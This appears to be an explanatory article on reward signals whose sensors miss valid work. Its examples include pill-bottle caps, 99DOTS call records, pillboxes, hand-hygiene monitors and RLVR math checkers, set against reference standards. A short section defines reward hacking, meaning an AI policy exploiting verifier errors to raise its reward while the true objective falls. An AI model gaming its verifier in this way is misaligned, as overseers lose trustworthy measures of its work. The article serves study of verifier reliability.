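# Reward signals that penalize legitimate behaviors their sensors cannot observe

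## What it means for a reward to miss valid work

A reward here is a number that a learner receives for what it has just done and comes to act on. The learner may be a person, a health program or an AI model. The number usually comes from an instrument, such as a device, a log or checking software. Many instruments register only some of the valid ways to do a task. Valid work done in an unregistered way then counts as failure, and a learner that follows the score has a reason to stop working that way.

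An electronic pill bottle, for example, has a chip in its cap that records the date and time of each opening, and clinicians read each opening as a dose taken. Suppose a patient on two doses a day removes both in the morning, swallows one, and carries the other in a pocket until swallowing it in the evening. The patient has followed the prescription, but the cap has recorded only one opening, so the evening dose is recorded as missed. Mason, Cho and colleagues (2022) call this habit "pocket dosing" in *Technologies for Medication Adherence Monitoring and Technology Assessment Criteria*.

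Software tests can also reject valid work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), an audit of a widely used set of programming tasks, describes a bug-fixing task whose tests import a function by a name that isn't in the task description. A model that fixes the bug completely but gives its function a different name scores zero.

### From behavior to reward

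Both cases follow the same sequence. The patient swallows a pill, or the model writes a patch. A sensor turns that behavior into a reading, here a time stamp or a log of test results. A rule then classifies the reading, for example as "dose missed" or "task unsolved". The class sets the reward, which might be a payment to the patient or a 1 or 0 in a training run, and the reward changes what the learner does next. In both examples the error enters at the sensor, and the later steps pass it on because they have no other information about the behavior.

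Here, a *sensor* is anything that turns behavior into a recorded signal, such as a pill-bottle cap or a test suite. A *valid route* is any way of doing the task that achieves what the designer wants, whether or not the sensor registers it. A *blind spot* is a set of valid routes that the sensor rarely or never registers. Pocketed doses are in the cap's blind spot, and correct patches with the wrong function name are in that test suite's.

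The chain ends with the learner's *policy*, which describes its current behavior. The textbook *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) defines a policy as a probability distribution over actions for each state the learner can be in. For a language model, the state is the prompt and the action is the response. The probabilities for each prompt add up to one, so making some responses more likely makes others less likely.

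AI researchers call their sensor a *verifier*. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a function that compares a model's answer with a reference answer and returns 1 if the two are equivalent and 0 if they are not. Training on these scores is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). RLVR has become one of the main ways to improve language models' reasoning, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors.

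Gupta and Joshi keep two rewards apart: *r\**, the reward the designer intends, and *r̃*, the reward the verifier gives out. Valid work goes missing when *r\** = 1 and *r̃* = 0. Some experimenters set up their tasks so that they can compute *r\** for every response, and this *oracle reward* lets them see what training really achieved. The learner has only *r̃*. As *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) sets out, training maximizes the probability that the verifier accepts a response, averaged over prompts and responses:

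*J* = E[*R*(*x*, *y*)], where *R* is 1 if the verifier accepts response *y* to prompt *x*, and 0 otherwise.

Correctness appears nowhere in that formula. A correct response that the verifier rejects adds exactly as much as a wrong one, which is nothing.

Gupta and Joshi call an error random if, once we know whether the response is correct, the error has nothing to do with the question or the response. They call it systematic if it depends on some property of the response, such as its format. A blind spot is a systematic error. A cap with a loose contact that misses one opening in twenty would instead make random errors, which penalize every habit alike and which the patient can do nothing about. The penalty for pocketing is systematic, so the patient can avoid it by no longer pocketing, just as a learner can avoid a blind spot's penalty by changing its behavior.

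### Counting the misses

Finding the cases a sensor misses requires a second, better measurement, which medicine calls a *reference standard*. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), a checklist for reporting studies of medical tests, defines it as the best available method for establishing whether a condition is present, and reserves "gold standard" for a method that makes no errors. The reference standard might be a urine test for the drug in the case of pills, or a review by experienced engineers in the case of code. Either can also be wrong, though ideally less often than the sensor.

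Take 100 invented cases. The reference standard finds 80 of them valid and 20 invalid, and the sensor sorts them like this:

| | Sensor accepts | Sensor rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Valid** | 60 (true positives) | 20 (false negatives) | 80 |
| **Invalid** | 2 (false positives) | 18 (true negatives) | 20 |
| **Total** | 62 | 38 | 100 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of valid cases that the sensor accepts, here 60 of 80, or 75%. The *false-negative rate* is the share of valid cases that it rejects, 20 of 80, or 25%. *Specificity* is the share of invalid cases that it rejects, 18 of 20, or 90%. These three rates use row totals as denominators, while the *false omission rate* uses a column total. *A comprehensive survey of error measures for evaluating binary decision making* gives it as false negatives divided by all rejected cases, which here is 20 of 38, or about 53%.

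The same 20 lost cases give a rate of 25% or 53%, depending on the denominator, and the two rates are easy to confuse. Xu and colleagues examined 226,000 answers that a rule-based math checker had rejected and found that 87,000 were correct, a false omission rate of 38.5%. In their abstract, they write that over 38% of "model-generated responses" suffer from false negatives, which sounds like a share of all the responses. If the checker had also accepted, say, 600,000 correct answers, its false-negative rate would have been about 13%.

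The false omission rate also depends on the share of cases that are valid. If the sensor in the table judged a weaker group, with 20 valid cases and 80 invalid ones, at the same sensitivity and specificity, it would reject 5 valid cases and 72 invalid ones. The false omission rate would drop from 53% to about 6%, and an auditor who sampled only the rejected cases could conclude that the sensor had improved.

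Bossuyt and colleagues warn that sensitivity is not a fixed property of a test either. Blind spots are one reason it varies. Suppose that 60 of the 80 valid cases in the table took route A, and the sensor accepted 57 of them, while the other 20 took route B, and it accepted 3. Sensitivity is then 95% on route A, 15% on route B and 75% overall. In a group whose valid work is split evenly between the routes, the same sensor would have an overall sensitivity of 55%.

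The size of a miss also depends on whether doses or people are counted. *The performance of digital technologies for measuring tuberculosis medication adherence* (Zary, Mohamed and colleagues, 2024) defines each of these measures twice, once for doses and once for people. Suppose a patient swallows all 60 doses prescribed for a month but takes six of them from a pocket, so the cap doesn't record them. Counted by dose, the cap misses 10%. But if the clinic calls a patient adherent only when the cap has recorded at least 95% of doses, it counts this fully adherent patient as non-adherent. Software tests can magnify a small miss in the same way. On the benchmark that OpenAI audited, a patch has to pass every test to earn any credit.

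### Three faults that look alike

A sensor that misses valid work is easy to confuse with two other faults.

The opposite error is accepting bad work. Mason and colleagues describe "curiosity openings", in which a patient opens the bottle and removes nothing, so the record shows a dose that nobody took. When an AI system learns to exploit errors of this kind, researchers call it reward hacking. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) defines reward hacking as a policy raising its trained reward while the true objective falls. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) defines it as optimizing for what the verifier accepts "rather than the intended task objective". A model that gives up a valid route because the route never scores meets part of the second definition, since it is following the acceptance criteria. But its answers may be as correct as before, in which case the first definition does not apply.

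The other fault lies in the task description. One task in OpenAI's audit came from a code change that fixed three problems in a mathematical function. The description covered only one of them, but the tests covered all three. Models often fixed the described problem and failed the tests for the other two. Here the other two fixes were real requirements, at least for the people who wrote the original change.

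OpenAI at first called tests with arbitrary demands "narrow" and tests with undisclosed requirements "wide". Its later audit of a successor benchmark, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, renamed these "overly strict tests" and "underspecified prompts" and added "low-coverage tests", which let incomplete fixes pass. That gives one category for each of the three faults. A fourth category, for misleading descriptions, can be hard to tell apart from the others. The Decoder's news report on the audit, *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, mentions a task whose description called for a single space where the hidden test required two. The test rejects valid work if the designer wanted one space, but the description is at fault if the designer wanted two.

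Most cases can be settled by asking whether the designer would accept the work after seeing exactly how it was done. A maintainer is unlikely to care that a helper function in a sound bug fix has an unexpected name, but may well care if a fix leaves two of three known problems in place.

The diagnosis matters because the repairs differ. An unstated requirement calls for a better description. If the sensor misses valid work, it needs to accept more, and if it accepts bad work, it needs to accept less, so fixing one of these problems can worsen the other. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) compares two open-source math checkers on the same 100 test answers. The looser checker accepted 10 wrong answers and the stricter one accepted none, but the stricter one could parse only 76 answers, while the looser one could parse 90. Strictness did no harm on this set, since both checkers accepted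 all 40 correct answers. Ray cautions that it can do harm elsewhere, because a verifier in real use may have to accept several valid formats.

A blind spot differs from a rule that requires one method on purpose. When a clinic requires a health worker to watch the patient take each dose, or a bank requires every payment to pass through a log that auditors can read, the method is part of what the designer wants, and work done another way is invalid. Nobody chose the restriction that a blind spot imposes, and the designer would not defend it after learning of it.

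### Why missed work gets less notice

When a sensor rejects a correct answer, it gives the same zero as for a failed attempt, so the score does not show whether the learner could do the task. OpenAI faced this problem when the best results on its benchmark rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% over six months, and it had to ask whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the dataset. To find out, OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers independently review each of 138 problems that one of its models had not consistently solved. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of these problems.

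It is easier to notice when a reward accepts bad work than when it misses valid work, because the training reward rises while a separate measure of quality does not. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* notes that earlier research detected hacking in roughly this way, using later evaluations and held-out tests. Missing valid work can also create a gap between reward and quality, but that gap looks like modest ability, which people don't usually investigate.

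Research has also paid more attention to false positives than to false negatives. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* assumes that the verifier never rejects a correct response, to concentrate on wrong responses that it accepts. Ray built three main collections of test cases, for math answers, software tool calls and code. The tool-call and code collections contain no correct cases, so they can't be used to measure a false-negative rate. Ray's reason, a fair one, is that false positives connect more directly to reward hacking. Gupta and Joshi find that false positives a model can learn to trigger sometimes make training collapse, whereas false negatives mostly take away learning signal. They still consider that loss a real problem, and in 2025 Xu and colleagues complained that the reliability of verifiers in training remained underexplored.

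Adaptation makes the problem even harder to see. The sensor described earlier accepts 95% of valid work on route A and 15% on route B. If everyone using route B switches to route A, the sensor will accept 76 of the 80 valid cases. Its measured sensitivity will rise from 75% to 95% even though the sensor has not changed, and an auditor who arrives after the switch will find only four rejected valid cases to examine.

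## What adherence devices miss, and how studies measured it

Researchers can measure unusually well how many taken doses a medication monitor misses, because a swallowed drug leaves traces in the body. A urine test gives the same result whether the pill came from the monitored bottle or a pocket, so comparing the test with the device's record shows how many doses the device missed. Much of the evidence comes from tuberculosis (TB), whose standard treatment is six months of daily pills. Health workers traditionally watched patients swallow each dose. As Zary and colleagues explain, this is expensive and can be intrusive, and many TB programs now use electronic devices that patients operate at home.

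### From swallowing to record

An electronic bottle cap's record is accurate only if the patient opens the bottle once per dose and swallows the prescribed amount straight away. Denhaerynck, Schäfer-Keller and colleagues (2008), in *Examining assumptions regarding valid electronic monitoring of medication therapy*, list the ways the record can be wrong. The cap misses doses because of pocket dosing, and also when the patient uses another supply of pills or screws the cap back on too quickly for the chip to register the opening. It records false doses when the patient opens the bottle to show it to a visitor, or opens it and swallows less than the full dose. In an earlier study they cite, 26% of HIV patients had opened the bottle without removing any pills.

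A digital pillbox works in much the same way but reports each opening to a server over the mobile network. *Real-time electronic drug monitoring* (Jimah, Haberer and colleagues, 2026) describes its use in a TB prevention trial with 3,905 participants at 31 sites. The box also sent a daily "heartbeat" signal whether or not anyone had opened it, so staff could tell a broken box from an unopened one, but they couldn't tell whether an unopened box meant a missed dose. Staff contacted anyone whose box recorded three or more missed doses in seven days. Pocket dosing could therefore set off the alert even when the participant took every pill.

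The device could also fail to record a dose that was taken because of a weak battery, poor network coverage or an electronic insert that sat wrongly in its box. Some participants avoided the box because it was bulky or they feared stigma. The researchers counted several openings on one day as a single dose to avoid recording doses that nobody took, but this doesn't help when someone opens the box out of curiosity on a day when they take nothing.

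The third device, 99DOTS, is a paper sleeve around a blister pack, with no electronics. When the patient pushes out the day's dose, a perforated flap breaks and reveals a hidden phone number. The patient calls the number for free, and a computer records the dose as taken. A patient who swallows the pill but doesn't call leaves the same record as one who never opened the pack. In *Measuring Tuberculosis Medication Adherence*, Subbaraman, Thomas and colleagues (2021) attribute the missing calls to poor signal, lack of access to a phone and weariness with the technology. The computer also records a false dose when a patient calls without swallowing the pill.

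In a similar system, patients send a text message instead of calling, but the network can lose the message even when the patient reports the dose correctly. Alacapa, Tadesse and colleagues (2025) explain in *Engagement With Digital Adherence Technologies as Measures of Intervention Fidelity* that pillboxes store records of their openings and upload them once the connection returns, whereas nothing automatically resends a lost text message.

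Ingestible sensors come closest to recording the swallowing itself. Flores, Peace and colleagues (2016), most of whom worked for the manufacturer, describe one such system. Each capsule contains a small chip with exposed magnesium and silver chloride, which act as a battery once stomach fluid reaches them. The chip then sends a radio signal for about half an hour to a reader on the patient's body, which passes a time-stamped record to a database. The record does not depend on where the patient kept the capsule or how many came out of the bottle together, but the reader has to be charged, working and on the body while the chip is transmitting.

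These sensors do well under supervision. In *Feasibility of an Ingestible Sensor-Based System for Monitoring Adherence to Tuberculosis Therapy* (Belknap, Weis and colleagues, 2013), staff watched 30 TB patients swallow 1,080 sensors of a different make, and the system detected 1,026 of them, or 95.0%. It also recorded three signals that matched no swallowed sensor. Badly inserted memory cards caused 34 of the 54 misses, and without those the detection rate was 98.1%. Flores and colleagues likewise left out four doses that went unrecorded because the reader wasn't charged, for a rate of 97.75%. *Direct Adherence Measurement Using an Ingestible Sensor Compared With Self-Reporting*, a study of heart patients, excluded all periods when the patient wasn't wearing the patch. These exclusions are reasonable for testing whether the chip and the reader work together, but they also remove the device's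 main blind spot from the results.

The detection rate was lower in a recent trial of everyday use. In *Feasibility, acceptability, and user perspective of a next-generation wrist-worn receiver*, Nimbalkar, Goodman and colleagues (2026) gave 15 people in Boston a month's supply of HIV prevention pills with built-in sensors. For the 12 people in the accuracy analysis, counts of leftover pills implied 343 swallowed doses, and the system detected 278, or 81%. The analysis left out one participant whose reader recorded nothing because of a programming error. Participants entered some undetected doses by hand, which raised the total to 318. They said they had forgotten to charge or wear the reader, had taken the pill somewhere else, or thought the reader had malfunctioned.

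Nimbalkar and colleagues call the system accurate, partly because its records correlated strongly with the pill counts (*r* = 0.75). But correlation is a poor test of whether a system fails to record doses, because the records of a system that missed exactly one dose in five for every patient would still correlate perfectly with the pill count.

### Testing the assumptions behind the cap

Researchers have often used electronic caps as a gold standard for checking other adherence measures. Denhaerynck and colleagues pointed out that this assumes that the cap works, that the patient swallows a prescribed dose right after each opening, and that monitoring doesn't change the patient's behavior. They tested these assumptions on 250 kidney transplant patients in Switzerland, who used the caps for three months. The patients noted any mismatches on a form and, at the end of the study, answered questions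 about how they had used the bottle.

Only one cap (0.4%) failed, and the 61 patients who had dropped theirs showed no visible damage to their records. The owner of the failed cap said that he had taken his medicine better than the data suggested, so an investigator spent a week unscrewing the cap and found that it registered nothing. It had recorded all the expected openings for two weeks and then fewer and fewer, which could easily be mistaken for a patient losing the habit of taking his medicine.

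Cap openings matched doses less well. Of the 249 patients with working caps, 155 (62%) reported at least one mismatch, but their notes led to only 1,084 corrections, or 2.4% of the 44,761 events in the final data. In 28% of the corrections, the patient had removed pills early and swallowed them later. Patients often explained mismatches by saying they had been going out, traveling or in a meeting. The true figures are probably higher, because the researchers relied on patients' own notes and had already excluded 34 people who hadn't followed the instructions well enough.

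Another 23 patients had periods, averaging 13.6 days, in which they didn't use the bottle properly. When the researchers removed these periods, the average share of correctly dosed days rose from 92.9% to 96.3%. On those figures, nearly half of the apparent non-adherence came from how people used the bottle. That estimate seems too high, because the removed days made up only about 1.4% of all monitored days and could not have produced the whole rise.

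Monitoring also seemed to affect behavior. The odds of missing a dose rose by about 30% a month, mostly during the first five weeks, and then leveled off. The researchers think the caps temporarily improved adherence, though they had no unmonitored group for comparison. The effect was small in practice, since leaving out the first 35 days lowered the average share of correctly dosed days only from 96.7% to 96.3%.

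The researchers also checked whether the patients who agreed to monitoring were typical. Of those who declined, 38.5% used a pill organizer, compared with 25.1% of participants. Patients who fill an organizer remove many pills at once, so cap openings don't show when they take each pill. Because organizer users were more likely to decline, a study of volunteers probably understates how much correct pill-taking a cap would miss among patients in general.

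### Checking phone calls against urine

The clearest measurement of a blind spot comes from India, where the government's TB program has used 99DOTS on a large scale. Thomas, Kumar and colleagues (2020) enrolled patients at 16 clinics in three cities for their study, *Evaluation of the Accuracy of 99DOTS, a Novel Cellphone-based Strategy*. At least three weeks later, researchers visited each patient's home unannounced on a randomly chosen day, because patients who expect a check may take their pills or make their calls more faithfully for a few days. The researchers tested each patient's urine for isoniazid, one of the main TB drugs, using reagents that change color when the drug is present.

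Nearly everyone tests positive 6 to 48 hours after a dose and negative after 72 hours. The test result varies in the first 6 hours and between 48 and 72 hours, periods that Thomas and colleagues call the "gray zone".

The researchers counted a patient as adherent according to 99DOTS if the record showed a dose 6 to 48 hours before the visit, and as non-adherent if the last recorded dose was more than 72 hours old. They left out patients who met neither definition, which removed 8% of the test results. Otherwise, someone who had correctly reported a last dose 60 hours earlier might have tested positive or negative for isoniazid, and the analysis would have counted some of those results as 99DOTS errors. The exclusion also makes the remaining disagreements easier to interpret, because everyone whom 99DOTS classed as non-adherent had gone more than three days without reporting a dose. Any isoniazid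 in their urine almost certainly came from a dose they hadn't reported.

This left 597 patients. Zary and colleagues give the counts:

| | Dose reported by phone | No dose reported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Isoniazid in urine** | 368 | 157 | 525 |
| **No isoniazid in urine** | 28 | 44 | 72 |
| **Total** | 396 | 201 | 597 |

99DOTS had a sensitivity of 70% (368 of 525) and a specificity of 61% (44 of 72), so its false-negative rate was 30%. But of the 201 patients it flagged as non-adherent, 157 had isoniazid in their urine, a false omission rate of 78%.

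A patient who is taking the medicine has a 30% chance of being wrongly flagged, but 78% of flagged patients are taking it, so a health worker would have to contact about ten of them to find two who had stopped. The second figure is much higher because 88% of all the patients had isoniazid in their urine, and a 30% error rate among them produced more flags than the other 72 patients could have, even if all 72 had been flagged.

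A missing dose report about doubled the odds that a patient had stopped, since 61% of the patients without isoniazid had reported no dose, compared with 30% of those with it. But those odds started at roughly 1 to 7, so they rose only to about 1 to 3.5.

99DOTS classified 69% of patients correctly. Assuming that everyone was taking the medicine would have been right for 88%, but it would have identified none of the 72 people who most needed help. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor way to judge a device like this.

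Calls also seemed to decline during treatment, while pill-taking stayed about the same. In the first two months, 71% of patients had called in the 6-to-48-hour window, compared with 64% in later months, a difference just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.051). The share with isoniazid in their urine was 90% in the early months and 87% later, which could easily be chance (*p* = 0.40). Someone who saw only the call records might have thought patients were abandoning treatment.

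When Subbaraman and colleagues reanalyzed the same cohort with a stricter rule, counting patients as adherent only if they had reported doses on at least two of three days, specificity rose to 70% but sensitivity fell to 61%. Simply asking patients when they had last missed a dose had a sensitivity of 78% and a specificity of 52%. This question and the daily calls were about equally good at separating adherent from nonadherent patients, each scoring 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

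The study probably makes 99DOTS look better than it is. About 22% of eligible patients either didn't enroll or weren't at home despite repeated visits, and Thomas and colleagues think those who took part may have been more willing to engage with their care, including the calls.

### When health workers fill in the missing calls

In practice, 99DOTS doesn't rely on patients' calls alone. When a patient hasn't called, a health worker is supposed to phone and ask about the missing dose, and can then record it as taken. Thomas and colleagues repeated their analysis with these reports included:

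| | Patients' calls only | With health workers' reports |
|---|---|---|
| **Taken and recorded** | 368 | 446 |
| **Taken but not recorded** | 157 | 79 |
| **Recorded but not taken** | 28 | 44 |
| **Neither taken nor recorded** | 44 | 28 |
| **Sensitivity** | 70% | 85% |
| **Specificity** | 61% | 39% |
| **False omission rate** | 78% | 74% |

Health workers' added reports cleared 94 of the 201 flagged patients, of whom 78 had isoniazid in their urine and 16 didn't. The reports thus cleared half of the patients the system had flagged wrongly, but also more than a third of those it had flagged correctly. Thomas and colleagues suspect that patients were reluctant to tell health workers they had stopped taking the drug. With the added reports, the system missed 44 of the 72 patients without isoniazid in their urine.

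The false omission rate hardly changed, because correct flags fell along with wrong ones. About three in four people on a health worker's shorter list would still have taken their medicine recently. Whether the change is an improvement depends on what the flags are for. It saves many unnecessary home visits but leaves more lapses undetected, and Zary and colleagues consider an undetected lapse potentially more worrying than a false alarm, because the clinic may not offer help in time.

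The same practice makes larger and newer data hard to interpret. Alacapa and colleagues analyzed 1.38 million treatment days from 9,511 TB patients in five countries, who used either pillboxes or text-message labels. On 219,684 of those days, no signal arrived. Health workers later recorded 156,664 of the silent days (71%) as taken and only 3,975 (2%) as missed, and they left 59,045 (27%) without any information. These corrections may undercount missed doses because they rest on what patients told health workers, without a urine test, and the Indian results show how often such reports can wrongly count someone who has stopped treatment as still taking it. Some corrections also came late. About 18% of label users and 9% of pillbox users had a run of more than seven silent days that staff took over a week to resolve or never resolved.

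### Errors that differ between groups

Of the 597 patients in the Indian study, 287 had HIV. Their calls missed more of the doses they took: sensitivity was 65%, compared with 74% for patients without HIV, a statistically significant difference. Yet a flag was more likely to be right for a patient with HIV. Among flagged patients, 83 of 115 with HIV (72%) had isoniazid in their urine, compared with 75 of 86 without HIV (87%). (These subgroup counts include one more wrongly flagged patient than the overall table, which doesn't affect the comparison.)

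The two results are consistent because a larger share of the patients with HIV really had stopped taking their medication. By the urine test, 17% of them were non-adherent, compared with 7% of the others, so a larger share of their flags were correct. An auditor who followed up only the flagged patients could therefore conclude that 99DOTS worked better for people with HIV. But if a program paid patients by recorded doses, those with HIV would lose more of the payments they had earned.

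Specificity was 66% for patients with HIV and 48% for those without, but the 48% figure is very uncertain because only 22 people without HIV had a negative urine test. It's also unclear whether HIV itself explains any of these differences, because all the patients with HIV attended clinics in Chennai or Vellore and all the patients without it attended clinics in Mumbai. Differences between the cities or their clinics could have produced the same pattern.

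### How other devices compare

Zary and colleagues searched the literature up to April 2023 for studies that had checked a TB adherence device against a reference standard. They found 13, with widely varying results:

| Device | Reference standard | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleeves with phone calls | Urine isoniazid test | 70–94% | 0–61% |
| Digital pillboxes | Pill count | 25–99% | 69–100% |
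| Ingestible sensors | Direct observation | 95% or more | Not estimated |
| Software that checks videos of pill-taking | Human reviewers | 95% | 55% |

Some of the extreme results are weak evidence about the devices. The specificity of 0% comes from a study in Manila in which only two of 103 people had a negative urine test, and both had reported a dose. The best pillbox result comes from 21 hospital inpatients in South Africa. The worst comes from 37 patients in Tanzania, whom the analysis counted as adherent only if the box had recorded every dose. When the threshold dropped to 95% of doses, sensitivity in the same group rose from 25% to 79%, while specificity fell from 69% to 15%.

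Accuracy also seems to depend on the setting. One study in the review gave pillboxes to 665 people in four countries who were taking weekly doses to prevent TB. Measured against pill counts, sensitivity was at least 96% in the United States, Spain and China, but only 54% in South Africa, where the boxes failed to identify 21 of the 46 people who had completed treatment.

Devices don't always miss many doses, however. In a Chinese study of 319 TB patients, researchers made unannounced home visits and tested urine for another TB drug, rifampicin. The pillbox had recorded an opening in the previous day for all but one of the 209 people who tested positive, and for only 5 of the 110 who tested negative. Zary and colleagues still rate the certainty of the evidence as very low for both pillboxes and sleeves, because the studies are few, inconsistent and open to bias. They rate it as moderate for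 the sensitivity of ingestible sensors, which the reviewed studies tested only under controlled conditions.

Newer work has improved the hardware more than the evidence about everyday use. One recent device weighs the pill bottle to calculate how many pills have been removed, so it can register when a patient takes out two doses together. In *Validation of the Sensal Health MyAide™ Smart Dock Medication Adherence Device* (2025), three graduate students removed mints from a bottle 144 times. Its records matched the students' logs on the number of mints every time, and on the time of removal in 99% of cases. The test covers only how accurately the device records removals, because the students didn't have to swallow the mints and took none from anywhere else.

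*Baseline determinants of adherence for drug-sensitive TB treatment*, a South African study that used smart pillboxes, acknowledges both kinds of error. Some participants had no incentive to keep their pills in the box, and others could have opened it without taking any. The study had no urine test to measure how often either happened.

### How far to trust the reference standards

The urine test also makes errors. According to Subbaraman and colleagues, it detects more than 99% of people who have taken a dose in the past day, but up to 12% of people who have taken nothing for three days may also test positive. At that rate, about ten patients in the 99DOTS study would have tested positive after they had stopped taking doses. Even if all ten were among the 157 patients counted as wrongly flagged, roughly 147 of the 201 flags would still have been wrong.

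A more important limit is that the test covers only about the last two days. A positive result means the patient took at least one dose in that time, so someone who takes a pill every other day will usually test positive. Thomas and colleagues accept that their 88% probably overstates daily adherence. Some of the 157 patients may have been skipping doses, and a call from a health worker might have helped them. The study shows only that patients who went more than three days without reporting a dose had seldom gone three days without medicine.

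Patients can also take a pill because they know a test is coming. *Evaluating adherence in an active-controlled HIV pre-exposure prophylaxis trial (PrEPVacc)* calls this "white coat dosing" and identifies it when someone has taken a dose in the last 48 hours but has longer-term drug levels that suggest fewer than two pills a week. A test that detects only doses from the last two days would miss it. Unannounced visits make it much less likely, which is one strength of the Indian study's design.

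Pill counts cover a longer period, but a missing pill may not have been swallowed. A Brazilian study of adolescents on HIV prevention pills, *Performance of indirect adherence measures for daily oral pre-exposure prophylaxis for HIV*, compared pill counts with drug levels in dried blood. The counts had a sensitivity of 97% but a specificity of only 38%, so they wrongly indicated adherence for 62% of the samples in which drug levels were too low to protect. When a pill count is the reference for testing a device, such errors can make the device look less sensitive than it is. If a patient throws a pill away without opening the monitored box, the pill counts as a taken dose that the box failed to record.

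Tests that work well in a researcher's hands can be less reliable at home. *Evaluating a biochemical TB medication adherence test* (Lee, Chen Liang and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,655 photos of urine isoniazid tests that TB patients in Argentina had done themselves. Half were positive, 22% were negative, and 27% gave no result because the control strip, which shows whether the test has worked, hadn't changed color properly. The researchers suggest that patients may have photographed the test too early or held it wrongly, or that damp had spoiled it. In 12% of the photos, color appeared only at the top of the test strip, possibly because fluid had leaked across from the control strip. If a clinic had counted every photo without a positive result as a missed dose, more than half of the missed doses it counted would have been failed tests. In the trial, staff were supposed to follow up with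 the patient whether the test was negative or gave no result.

Agreement between two imperfect measures can also be misleading. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Technology and Doctors Combine to Pinpoint Patients Who Don’t Take Their Meds* (2019) describes a study of 87 young people with kidney disease. Electronic pillbox data and clinicians' assessments each put non-adherence at 34.5%, but the two measures disagreed about which patients were non-adherent. The totals might be good enough for estimating how common non-adherence is, but not for deciding whom to call or reward.

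### The same problem in hand hygiene

Hospitals face a similar problem when they monitor whether staff clean their hands. *Introduction of an electronic monitoring system for monitoring compliance* describes a system with sensors in the larger bottles of alcohol handrub but, at first, none in the pocket-size bottles staff could also use. A nurse who cleaned both hands properly from a pocket bottle would leave no record, and the paper notes that it may have underestimated compliance for this reason.

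The system's matching rule could add further misses. It counted hand cleaning only within 90 seconds before or after the moment that called for it, so the software could fail to credit cleaning that a sensor had registered correctly.

During the study, the researchers advised staff to use the larger bottles. This would have made the record more complete by changing what staff did, even if their hands were no cleaner. Guitart, Robert and colleagues (2021) tested a later device in *Assessing the accuracy of a new hand hygiene monitoring device (SmartRub®)*. It combines a wristband with a pocket-size dispenser, and measures how much handrub comes out and how long the wearer rubs it in.

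## When an answer checker rejects a correct answer

The programs that check AI models' answers also have blind spots, but these are easier to study than a pill-bottle cap's because researchers can save every rejected answer and have people or stronger models judge it again. Most of this research is on math, where reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is especially common.

In RLVR, a model makes several attempts at each problem, often eight, and a checker scores each one 1 or 0. A widely used training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then turns each score *r* into an "advantage":

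*A* = (*r* − mean score of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's scores + a tiny constant)

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one of eight attempts scores 1, its advantage is about 2.6, and the other seven each get about −0.4. If the checker rejects the one correct attempt, all eight score 0, every advantage is 0, and the model learns nothing from the problem.

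### Three steps at which a correct answer can fail

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a trigonometry problem whose reference answer is π/4. The model answers 45°, which is the same angle, but a rule-based checker rejects it.

A rule-based checker must first extract the final answer from a response that may be several pages long. The prompt usually tells the model to put its answer in a box, using a command from the typesetting language LaTeX, and the checker copies the contents of the box. A model that ends with "so the angle is 45°" and no box may therefore score zero. According to Gupta and Joshi, extraction alone can shift scores on MATH, a standard set of competition problems, by up to 10 points.

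Next, the checker normalizes both answers by removing differences that shouldn't matter, such as extra spaces or different LaTeX commands for the same fraction. It can remove only the differences its programmers anticipated. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote reference answers without changing their meaning and found that spaces and punctuation caused 93% of one checker's wrong rejections. Normalization can also remove too much, such as the degree sign, which would leave the model's answer as plain 45.

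Finally, the checker compares the two answers. The simplest programs compare them character by character. Others calculate both values and allow a small difference, or use algebra software to test whether the expressions are equal. None of these methods would match 45 with π/4, which is about 0.785. The answers agree only because the question asks for an angle, and rule-based checkers usually process only the two answers.

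### Re-judging 226,000 rejected answers

In their TinyV study, Xu and colleagues measured how often a checker rejects correct answers. They had a small DeepSeek reasoning model attempt more than 250,000 math problems four times each, and scored the attempts with Prime Verifier, a popular rule-based checker. They kept only the 226,000 rejected responses that contained a boxed answer, so the study doesn't count correct answers rejected for lacking a box.

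Two larger language models, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Grok-3-mini, then judged the rejected responses again. The researchers counted a response as wrongly rejected only if both models called it correct. They counted 87,000 such responses (38.5%), which came from 40,000 of the 95,000 problems involved. The researchers read a random 200 of these responses and disagreed with the models about only one, which lacked part of the solution. This check shows that the models seldom passed a wrong answer, but not how many correct answers remained among the other 139,000 responses.

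Whether some of the 87,000 cases count as wrongful rejections also depends on how strict the designer wants to be. The study treats differences such as 85.71 for 600/7 and 1.3% for 1.27% as harmless, but many examiners would mark these answers wrong if the question asked for an exact answer.

The 38.5% is a false omission rate, but people often quote it as a false-negative rate. Xin, for example, mentions "reported false-negative rates near 38%", apparently the same figure taken secondhand from another paper.

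Xu and colleagues used Grok-3-mini to sort the wrong rejections by cause. The most common was ordinary language in either answer, followed by formatting and then by mathematical notation:

| Cause | Reference answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Language** | Any odd number of participants | odd |
| **Language** | 16, 3, 1, 1 | w=16, d=3, a=1, b=1 |
| **Formatting** | 18.8° | 18.8 |
| **Formatting** | N = n | n |
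| **Notation** | (−∞, −5) | k < −5 |
| **Notation** | 2:1 | 2/1 |

The worst results came from a collection of Chinese school problems, where more than half of the rejected answers were correct. In one problem, the reference answer is a full sentence giving the rents of two types of hotel room, while the model lists the two amounts, labeled A and B.

### Misses during training, and a small second checker

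The same researchers also re-judged attempts made during training. They trained two seven-billion-parameter models on 5,000 hard problems, with eight attempts per problem. Early in training, Prime Verifier rejected all eight attempts on 50% of the problems, but re-judging found no correct attempt on only 35%. So on about 15% of the problems, the model had produced at least one correct answer and learned nothing from it. The gap narrowed later in training.

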